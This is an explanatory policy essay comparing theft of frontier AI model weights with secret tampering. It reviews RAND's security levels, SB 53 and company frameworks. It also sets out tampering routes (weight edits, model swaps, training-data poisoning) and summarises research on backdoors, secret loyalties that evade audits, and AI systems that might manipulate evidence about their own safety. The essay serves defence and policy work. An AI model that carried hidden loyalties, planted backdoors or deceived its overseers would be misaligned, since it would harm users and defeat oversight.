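# Comparing the risks of frontier model weight tampering with those of weight theft

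## What stealing and tampering with model weights mean

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and they determine what it can do and how it behaves. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, may take up terabytes. An intruder who reaches a developer's systems can steal the weights by copying them, or can tamper with the model so that it no longer behaves as its developer intended. Security writing for AI developers has dealt mostly with theft, but since 2025 several researchers have argued that secret tampering deserves comparable attention. Judging that argument takes care because "tampering" covers attacks that have little in common beyond their result.

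### How a model comes about, and who can reach it

A language model consists of a fixed layout of calculations, called its architecture, and billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and after each batch a program shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. The long first stage, pre-training, uses text that companies largely scrape from the public internet. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using smaller and mostly private collections of example answers and human ratings. Nobody writes the finished model's behaviour as instructions, so nobody can check the file by looking for a line that should not be there.

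Developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They test the last one, approve it and copy it to the servers that answer users' requests. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gives an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

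RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Ordinary customers of the public service exchange text with the model without access to the weights file, whereas an organisation that runs the model itself has a copy on site. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many of the developer's own staff should have access. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people is cut to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. More people can influence the weights than can access them directly, including everyone who prepares training data or maintains the training code and, where the data comes from the public internet, outsiders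 with no account on the developer's systems.

Developers also use each model to help build the next, having it write code and generate training text. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that a compromised model could pass hidden aims to its successor through such text. This would not happen automatically. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on models that covertly serve someone, lists where it would have to happen: the successor's training data, decisions about its design, direct changes to its weights or checkpoints, and the instructions and reward processes that shape its behavior.

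### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers try to protect three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and stealing a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and planting hidden behaviour in a model breaches it. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and the standard AI example of an attack on it is a flood of junk traffic that knocks a data centre offline. Banerjee and Aarne, who give these examples, think market incentives protect availability fairly well because outages cost revenue. A comparison of theft with tampering mainly concerns confidentiality and integrity.

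Weight theft, or exfiltration, is the copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control. People often use "stealing a model" more loosely to include distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. This produces an imitation without copying the original's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by large-scale distillation. RAND covers mimicry alongside theft, which is reasonable for a company worried about losing its lead, but defending against distillation requires monitoring customers' queries rather than securing the file that holds the weights.

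### Two kinds of tampering

Tampering is any secret or unauthorised change to what a model does, made through its weights or its training. In direct tampering, the attacker edits a finished weight file or replaces it (a model swap) with the file of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. In tampering through training, the attacker corrupts the training data or process so that the developer's own machines produce the altered model, and may never access the weight file.

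The difference matters most for checksums. A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can record the checksums of the approved model's files, sign the list, and have every server recompute them before loading the model. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on attacks against memory components in language models, built such a check and ran it on a full production model. The untouched files passed. After the researchers installed their altered numbers, the check rejected the model and identified exactly the six blocks they had changed.

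If corruption enters through the training data in March and training finishes in June, the file the developer fingerprints in June is already corrupted. Every server will then correctly confirm that it is running the file the developer approved. *BadEngram* acknowledges that the check does not detect a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it. The developer could not have solved this by checking sooner because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare them with.

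Checksums have gaps against direct tampering too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes attackers who alter weights in storage, in distribution, during loading, or in a processor's memory after the check has passed. A thief with the signing key could also sign any weights as genuine. Engineers can try to close these gaps, since the method works in principle against direct tampering, but it cannot detect tampering through training. A provenance record helps more there. It is a signed history of a model's training that sets out the process, the data and the people who approved it. Investigators can use it to learn which data went in, but not whether the data were harmless.

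An argument about direct tampering may not hold for tampering through training, and vice versa. The claim that tampering is easy to notice because the fingerprint changes holds only for direct tampering. The claim that tampering needs no break-in because anyone can post text on the internet holds only for one form of tampering through training. It is also easy to overgeneralise about direct tampering. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct modification of weights as a lower priority because it is relatively easy to detect, but their examples are crude: setting weights to zero, which is obvious on inspection, and adding random noise, which makes the model's error rate jump. A competent model swapped in for the original need not show either sign. They do treat such a swap as a serious worry, and propose checksums as a defence. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may never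 look at the evidence they hold.

### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Attackers also tamper with models for different purposes. Model sabotage is meant to make a model worse, for example by making it less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion is meant to make it serve the attacker. Attackers can pursue either aim with either method. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, although Banerjee says some attacks might hurt a model in real use without lowering its test scores. Subversion may not show up in these tests, because a subverted model may still do its ordinary work perfectly well.

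The crudest form of subversion is a general slant, such as sympathy for one government, which evaluators can find by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne's examples include a coding assistant that writes subtly flawed code only when it recognises a US government project, and a military drone that malfunctions when it detects a certain visual marker.

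A secret loyalty is a deliberately trained, undisclosed tendency to advance one actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls this actor the principal, who might be a hostile state or an executive of the AI company itself. An attacker who installs an ordinary backdoor chooses the trigger and the resulting behavior in advance, but one who installs a full secret loyalty chooses only the goal and leaves the model to work out when and how to serve it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares such a model to a human spy, who appears to serve one institution while working for someone else.

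Sources disagree on where to draw the line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. Forethought uses "secret loyalty" only for systems that flexibly pursue their hidden controller's interests, which excludes those with a few pre-selected abnormal behaviours. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, uses the term more broadly. It grades loyalties by how widely they activate, from responding to a single password to constantly watching for opportunities, and by how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. Under this scheme, a password-triggered backdoor that serves a principal counts as a very narrow loyalty.

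Whether secret loyalties already exist depends on the definition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. Otherwise the models behaved as normal assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1 in 100 where the politician was someone else. They also trained a plain backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase, into one of the models. It worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000. These models have secret loyalties by the broader definition, but by Forethought's they are at most a step towards them. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that the models of the time still lacked the awareness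 and agency to scheme for an attacker without a trigger.

Tampering also requires intent. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's information about its own origins. If xAI is right, this was not tampering, and the case only illustrates what a model's loyalty might look like to an outside observer.

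### The copy and the original

A thief gains a copy of the weights and leaves the original intact, so people who use the original notice nothing. Any harm comes from what the thief does with the copy on other computers, beyond the developer's monitoring. A tamperer gains no copy but affects everyone who relies on the original. The developer keeps running the altered model, pays for the computing, and delivers the attacker's changes to its customers. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant with a backdoor that goes unnoticed for nine months after release, by which time every system that programmers have updated with its help is suspect.

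Tampering can also give an attacker part of what a thief gets. Banerjee describes a backdoor whose password would unlock a version of the model without its safety restrictions. An attacker with that password could use this version through ordinary access to the model, without a copy of the weights.

One intruder may both steal weights and tamper with them. RAND's list of severe breaches includes one at Google in which, according to a 2010 report in *Wired*, the hackers had the ability to alter source code. That case involved source code, not weights, and permission to read a file does not always include permission to overwrite it. Still, the access needed for theft will often help an intruder start tampering. A stolen copy would also be useful for a model swap, since the thief could retrain it at leisure and then try to put it back.

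RAND's established scale for protection against theft has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the strength of attacker a system should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet meet SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below SL3. Faisal describes the scale as covering tampering too, but RAND studied only theft, copying and mimicry. Many of the same precautions would hinder a tamperer, but a company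 could reach SL4 and still train its next model on poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent levels for integrity.

Whether protecting weights from tampering is as urgent as protecting them from theft depends on who would want an altered model more than a copy, and whether it is easier to change the weights undetected than to extract terabytes of data. It also depends on how soon anyone would notice and who would be harmed in the meantime. A developer can't recall a stolen copy. It can withdraw a model after discovering tampering, but not the code the model has already written or the successors it has helped to train. Developers also have to cover both risks from one security budget, and while some defences protect against both attacks, others help against only one.

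## How security guidance for AI developers came to centre on theft

Much of the guidance on protecting frontier models draws on a 2024 RAND report that set out five levels of security against theft. Some later documents have begun to add tampering to this framework. The focus on theft gives developers a reason to spend more on preventing theft than tampering if experts compared the two attacks and found theft worse, but little reason if theft was simply the problem people studied first.

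### How RAND built its levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. With advice from experts, the team sorted attackers into five levels of capability. It then compiled 38 ways to gain access to model weights, which it calls attack vectors, ranging from cracked passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND included a vector if the team found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

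The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. Each score was an estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker steal weights, even as one step in a longer operation. RAND placed each defensive measure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers could plausibly use the vector it blocks. It then adjusted the result over several rounds with the experts.

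The focus on theft carries over from each step to the next. Under RAND's definition of success, an intruder who could overwrite a weight file but not copy it would have failed. RAND left out training-data poisoning because it is less likely to form part of a weight theft, so the security levels had no obvious place for measures against it. The 38 attack vectors do include some tampering, such as backdoors in access-control products and deliberately compromised machine-learning software, but these change the software around the model, and RAND lists them because they help an attacker reach and copy the weights.

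The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. This largely applies to tampering too, since an employee with legitimate access may be able to change a model as well as copy it.

The scope chapter of RAND's study explicitly limits the work to "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and adds that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters. Someone who sees "SL3" or "SL4" in a company's policy but hasn't read that chapter is not told about this limit.

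### RAND's reasons

RAND argues for concentrating on weights partly because of the resources needed to produce them. To reproduce a frontier model independently, an attacker needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that the developer used. An attacker who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap. Nobody then restricts or monitors how the attacker uses the model.

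This is a good argument for guarding the weights before guarding the source code. It is a weaker argument that copying the weights is worse than altering them, because a file that concentrates so much value also suits a tamperer, who can reach every user of the model by changing it. For theft in particular, RAND establishes that a thief's costs are low once the break-in has succeeded. It made no corresponding estimate for tampering, so its argument cannot be used to rank the two.

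RAND also thought weights were easier to protect than the other parts of an AI system. Many researchers need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorise it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial vendors, so the developer has no exclusive control over them. The weights' large size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that resists copying.

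Much of this reasoning applies only to secrecy. The file's size hinders someone who has to copy it out, but not someone who alters it in place. A study of theft can reasonably leave out training data that are already public, while a study of tampering would have to include them because outsiders can add to public data. RAND also remarks that securing specific copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. That holds for theft, but people who download the model still need to know that nobody has altered their copy.

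Theft was a sensible place for RAND to begin, because a study of every attack on every part of an AI system would have been unmanageable. But RAND's decision to focus on theft was not a finding that tampering matters less.

### Other pressures in the same direction

RAND was not alone in worrying about theft, and several other things pushed developers the same way.

The first leaks made the worry about theft concrete. In its introduction, RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports from March 2023 on Meta's LLaMA and from January 2024 on a model by the French company Mistral. It cites no comparable case of tampering with a frontier model, though it was not looking for one. Leaks are a poor guide to how often each attack happens, because a leak becomes known when the file appears online,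 whereas a developer may not know that someone has secretly altered its model. RAND similarly says of hacking by states that most advanced intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public. Outside AI, there are well-known cases of sabotage. RAND's list of severe breaches includes the Iranian nuclear programme, and the best-known attack on that programme, the Stuxnet malware, damaged centrifuges.

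Commercial interest also favours protection against theft. RAND notes that companies always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and that concern about national security added to it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal to the US government by Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, argues that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property but bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises an AI system. If a foreign adversary plants backdoors for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. This assumes that nobody finds the backdoor before the war, since a company that had to admit to one would presumably lose customers. Even so, companies have less incentive to guard against backdoors than against theft, and a company that looks hard for backdoors is more likely to have to announce one.

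A third pressure is the fear of proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people no developer supervises. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in February of that year that preventing theft of the weights is especially important because access to them "allows removal of most safeguards". A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon and can ban users who keep asking, but someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

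Safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks, reflect this concern about theft in their structure. They define capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, and call for stronger security once a model crosses one. This approach suits theft because the harm a thief can do depends largely on what the model can do. The harm from tampering depends just as much on who relies on the model and what they let it access. A mediocre model that writes control software for an electricity company could be well worth subverting even if its capabilities are far below every threshold.

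These frameworks predate RAND's final report. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, and RAND cites both. A previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does address tampering. It defines its security standards as protecting models from "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise" and includes maintaining their integrity as an aim, but this definition does not itself require any specific measure.

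The US executive order on AI of October 2023 is a weak explanation for the focus on theft. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed and President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed the Commerce Department to have developers of the most powerful models report how they protected their weights and how they protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. If the order had set the agenda, guidance would have covered both. The only executive order that RAND's introduction cites is an earlier one on racial equity.

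### How RAND's scale became the default

The preoccupation with theft predates RAND's report. Eighteen of the report's 32 interviewees worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, so it must partly record how those organisations already thought. The emphasis on theft is found mainly in guidance about frontier models. Security guidance for AI in general also addresses tampering. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code meant to become the basis of a global standard, puts data poisoning first in its list of the security risks that distinguish AI from other software.

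Anthropic had already set out numbered AI Safety Levels in its 2023 policy, with security standards that depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are. RAND's levels are based on the attacker instead, so they can describe any company's security, and other writers quickly adopted them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, hosts a template for company policies. One version of this *Safety Security Framework* calls for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The August 2025 version omits the level number from the corresponding passage but still calls for weights to be encrypted. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, cites RAND's report as its example of the guidance companies should refer to when describing their security. The current edition of Anthropic's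 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses SL4 as a reference point.

Nevo used RAND's scale to criticise AI companies. Google DeepMind then planned to raise security only to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and SL2 does not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both criticisms may be fair, but a company that responded by moving up RAND's scale would mainly improve its protection against theft.

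The field is also small. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of RAND's levels. Its acknowledgments and RAND's both list Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. When the same experts advise on successive documents, a decision about scope can be repeated in many of them without anyone having to defend it again.

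The most likely explanation is that companies already worried most about theft, and RAND gave them a way to measure how well they were preventing it. There was no equivalent scale for integrity, which made it harder to write policies or set targets for tampering. RAND's vectors were routes to theft, so the experts' scores for them don't compare theft with tampering. The prominence of theft in later documents is therefore weak evidence that specialists consider it the greater danger.

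### Wider aims since 2025

Nevo's proposal was an early sign of change. It calls for a national effort to protect American AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". It points out that companies increasingly use AI for cyberdefence, and that relying on compromised AI systems would leave software less secure than before. It recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, against "exfiltration or unilateral modification". It would also have intelligence agencies report on threats of modification and sabotage as well as theft.

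The analysis had changed less than the aim. Nevo reprints RAND's table of attack vectors, now as a summary of threats to AI systems in general, but the table still omits poisoned training data. None of the proposed measures is aimed at training data either. Someone who planned a security programme from that table would prepare for many kinds of break-in but overlook data poisoning, which doesn't require one.

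In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published in February 2025, the purpose of security measures is "to prevent the exfiltration of model weights". Version 3.1, published in April 2026, broadened this to preventing "exfiltration or unauthorized modification". However, another passage in version 3.1 still gives exfiltration as its only example of what security measures prevent, and the definition of misuse covers attackers who use "deployed or exfiltrated models" but not those who alter one.

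RAND's next major study in the area also dealt with secrecy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five levels of protection against unauthorised disclosure. Such knowledge is very hard to guard because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. The study's main remedy is to divide the knowledge up so that few people hold a complete insight. At the higher levels of protection, developers might need isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work.

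In 2024 RAND set architecture aside partly because it was much harder to protect than weights. Two years later a RAND team that again included Nevo took on know-how that was similarly hard to protect, but there were still no security levels for integrity. Difficulty alone can't explain that omission. The framework extends easily from one secret to another because its attack vectors and scores all describe ways of getting information out. To cover tampering, RAND would need a new definition of a successful attack and a new list of attack routes.

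The SL5 draft of March 2026 goes further than any of these. Members of the SL5 Task Force wrote it. The task force is a non-profit effort, founded a year earlier, that draws on security engineers from frontier laboratories and government specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, credits RAND with the blueprint for protecting weights, but the draft's stated objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assets it covers include the weights, research, software and the inputs to a model, which an attacker could use to poison or backdoor the model.

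The wider scope follows from the attacker Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Their main case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and they note that rival states would want either to acquire that ability or to keep others from having it. A state that hopes to catch up will want the weights. If it mainly wants to hold a rival back, sabotage may serve it better, and a standard that dealt only with theft would not address that threat.

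Even this draft does not treat theft and tampering equally. It bases its rules for buildings on US government standards for secure facilities, and which rules apply depends on whether the developer is mainly concerned with the theft of weights and encryption keys or is also worried about sabotage. A developer could therefore design its buildings with only theft in mind. The draft does require developers to screen outside data for malicious content, but it acknowledges that the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers, and it lists the problem among its open questions. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions may treat the two attacks more equally.

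The draft also broadens the meaning of SL5 to include tampering, whereas RAND's definition covers only theft. Having two definitions may partly explain why some press accounts treat the whole scale as covering tampering. A company that reports a security level would need to say whose definition it has met.

### What current laws and frameworks require

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in September 2025, treats weight theft and weight tampering more evenly than most of the voluntary documents do. The table compares it with the others.

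| Document | Status | Theft of weights | Changes to weights | Corrupted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 report | Voluntary guidance | Five levels of protection | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| European Commission, code of practice | Voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act | Named as a risk, with detailed measures | No separate aim; vetting of staff with write access | Check training data for signs of tampering |
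| California's SB 53 | Law | Developer must describe its protections and follow them | Same duty, in the same clause | No specific duty |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Company policy | Stated aim of security measures | Stated aim since the wording changed | Not part of the stated aim |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry | Recommended from the lowest weapons threshold | Recommended at higher thresholds | Plan to log and review training |
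| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | Voluntary draft standard | Objective | Objective | Screen all outside data |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of protection against either. A company could therefore comply while guarding strictly against copying and lightly against modification, as long as it described both protections honestly and did what it described.

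The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This condition can leave both theft and tampering unreported. A thief may do harm much later and on another continent, where nobody connects it with the stolen file, and a subverted coding assistant could cause enormous losses without injuring anyone. Losses above $1 billion can qualify under a separate heading, but only if the model did one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Flawed code that a human programmer read and accepted probably would not meet that test. Because the deadline runs from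 discovery, a developer does not have to report tampering it never notices.

It is also unclear whether SB 53's wording covers tampering through training. The law defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts. If someone secretly adds poisoned documents to the data, the weights change during a training run that the developer authorised. A court could read "unauthorized modification" broadly enough to include this, or could limit it to someone altering a finished file. The narrower reading would exclude tampering through training, which checksums cannot detect.

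The European code has almost the opposite pattern. Its security commitment is directed at risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and does not mention modification. Its list of potential sources of risk includes vulnerability to exfiltration, but tampering could fall only under broader entries such as poor infrastructure security. For unreleased weights, signatories should keep a register of every device that holds a copy, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and transit. Encryption and tightly controlled computing environments would also hinder some tamperers, but the code introduces them as protection against unauthorised access.

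The code addresses tampering under insider threats. It calls for background checks on people with "read or write access" to unreleased weights, and for companies to check training data "for indications of tampering". It therefore explicitly covers corrupted training data, which SB 53 may not. It doesn't specify how thorough the data check should be, and companies may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

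One of the code's exemptions reflects the assumption that the threat is theft. A company need not apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible for theft, because a thief would gain little that is not already free. But a cheaper, weaker model may have millions of users, and the existence of a stronger free model does not protect them from tampering. The commitment also lapses when a company publishes a model's weights, although people who download the model later still depend on getting an unaltered copy. How much these gaps matter depends partly on how many companies the rules cover. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15.

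The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if one developer held back while others pressed on. At the lowest threshold, where a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the recommended security measures concern theft. Once a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, the recommendations extend to "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic suggests that this would require security roughly at RAND's SL4. RAND never tested its levels against modification, so SL4 is better supported as a standard for preventing theft than for preventing modification.

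The recommendations are strictest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer with such models should be able to make a strong argument that nobody has deliberately or inadvertently trained them with dangerous goals. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying conduct by insiders, and training processes or data that conflict with its published constitution for its models. This is a fairly specific measure against tampering through training, but Anthropic describes the items in its safety roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. The policy also warns that AI systems this capable may be able to manipulate much of the evidence about their own safety, which would include logs that other AI systems review.

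Most of these texts depend on the word "unauthorised", which suits theft because a company's leaders have little reason to steal from themselves. The word suits tampering less well, because the person a model is secretly made loyal to could be an executive of the company that builds it. If that executive orders the change through the proper channels, it is hard to call it unauthorised, and the employees who carry it out have passed their background checks. To address this, Anthropic recommends that developers control what any insider can do with their models, "up to and including the company's CEO", and account for unauthorised modification by people with the highest access. These controls are among the measures that Anthropic recommends to the industry without committing to adopt them on its own.

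## The routes by which a model can be tampered with

An executive, a hacker with stolen credentials and a stranger who posts text online could all change a model, but they would need different access and have different degrees of control over the result. According to an OECD summary, NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the property the attacker wants to violate, the attacker's access and capabilities, and how much the attacker knows about the learning process.

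Attackers can tamper with a language model by four main routes. They can edit its weight file, replace the file with another model's, corrupt the public text that goes into pre-training, or corrupt the private data that goes into post-training. Banerjee and Aarne think it quite plausible that attackers would also plant bugs in the training software to slow a developer down, but leave this out of their analysis because it targets the infrastructure around the model.

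### Editing the weight file

To edit weights directly, an attacker needs write access to the developer's storage or access to the memory of the machines that run them. The crudest edits, zeroing weights and adding random noise, can damage a model but can't teach it anything, so they are useful only for sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne rank them low because the damage is easy to see.

Their reasoning doesn't extend to precise edits. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model a plain-language description of a backdoor and had it rewrite the weights of three small open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The edited models had to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger was supposed to make them call positive reviews negative. It did so about 99% of the time on the type of review used for the editing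 and about 98% on another type. Average scores on general tests moved by less than two points, and one edit changed only 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Checking for zeros or a jump in error would not reveal such an edit.

This was an easy task with two possible answers, and the models are tiny by frontier standards. Inputs that merely resembled the trigger also raised error rates by about 4 to 6 percentage points in the worst conditions. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a precise editing technique that worked on models of up to 13 billion parameters and produced backdoors that lasted through later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A checksum would expose a precise edit as readily as a crude one, so the case for ranking all direct edits low depends on developers actually comparing checksums, which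 is a weaker assurance than the edits being obvious.

### Replacing the file

To replace a model, an attacker needs write access to the systems that serve it and a substitute good enough that users don't notice the change. For a frontier model, the substitute would probably be a stolen copy of the original that the attacker has retrained.

Replacement gives the attacker more control than any other route. The attacker chooses all the additional training data, can test the result privately, and can discard failed versions until one works. None of this data passes through the developer's filters, so, as Banerjee points out, even perfect protection of the developer's training data would not help. The attacker's changes also don't have to persist through the rest of the developer's training before the model reaches users.

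An attacker who replaces the weight file on the servers will fail if the servers check the file against a trusted checksum. Even a successful replacement may be short-lived, because a developer normally builds the next version from its own stored checkpoint. An attacker who replaced only the copy on the servers would lose control at the next update and have to break in again.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says that frontier companies probably do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. If so, it argues, swapping in a model that the attacker has explicitly trained to be loyal is probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI, and could be much easier than sophisticated data poisoning. The note describes itself as rough, and its view of current security is a guess that does not draw on an inspection of any company's systems. Its comparison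 of difficulty still seems right, because an attacker who can already overwrite the deployed model gains little by poisoning its training data instead.

### Corrupting public pre-training data

Anyone who can publish text online can try to poison a model's training data. The attacker posts material, a crawler collects it, and the developer's training run builds the association the attacker wants into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect. The text also enters early in training, so post-training may remove what the model learned from it.

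Much of the earlier research on getting poisoned text into training sets looked at established sources such as Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines public discussion pages, where outsiders can add text to websites they don't own. It presents a way to estimate how much of this text would remain after web crawling and data curation. The analysis suggests that this route is feasible, but also implies that counting poisoned pages on the web is of little use without an estimate of how many reach the training set.

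The best-known experiment on what happens next is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of clean text grew with model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

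The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

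Previous work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have been about 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the model's training data. If the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow, the additional clean data doesn't make larger models safer from this attack.

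Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They added this one by resuming training of an existing model. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### What 250 documents do not prove

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger, so the result doesn't establish that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, as Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for extracting data from a frontier model. Gibberish was convenient because researchers can measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned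 to follow instructions. The team also put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents did not have to get past a crawler or a filter, and a filter might well reject pages that end in nonsense.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may not always be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also used gibberish and language switching, found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed.

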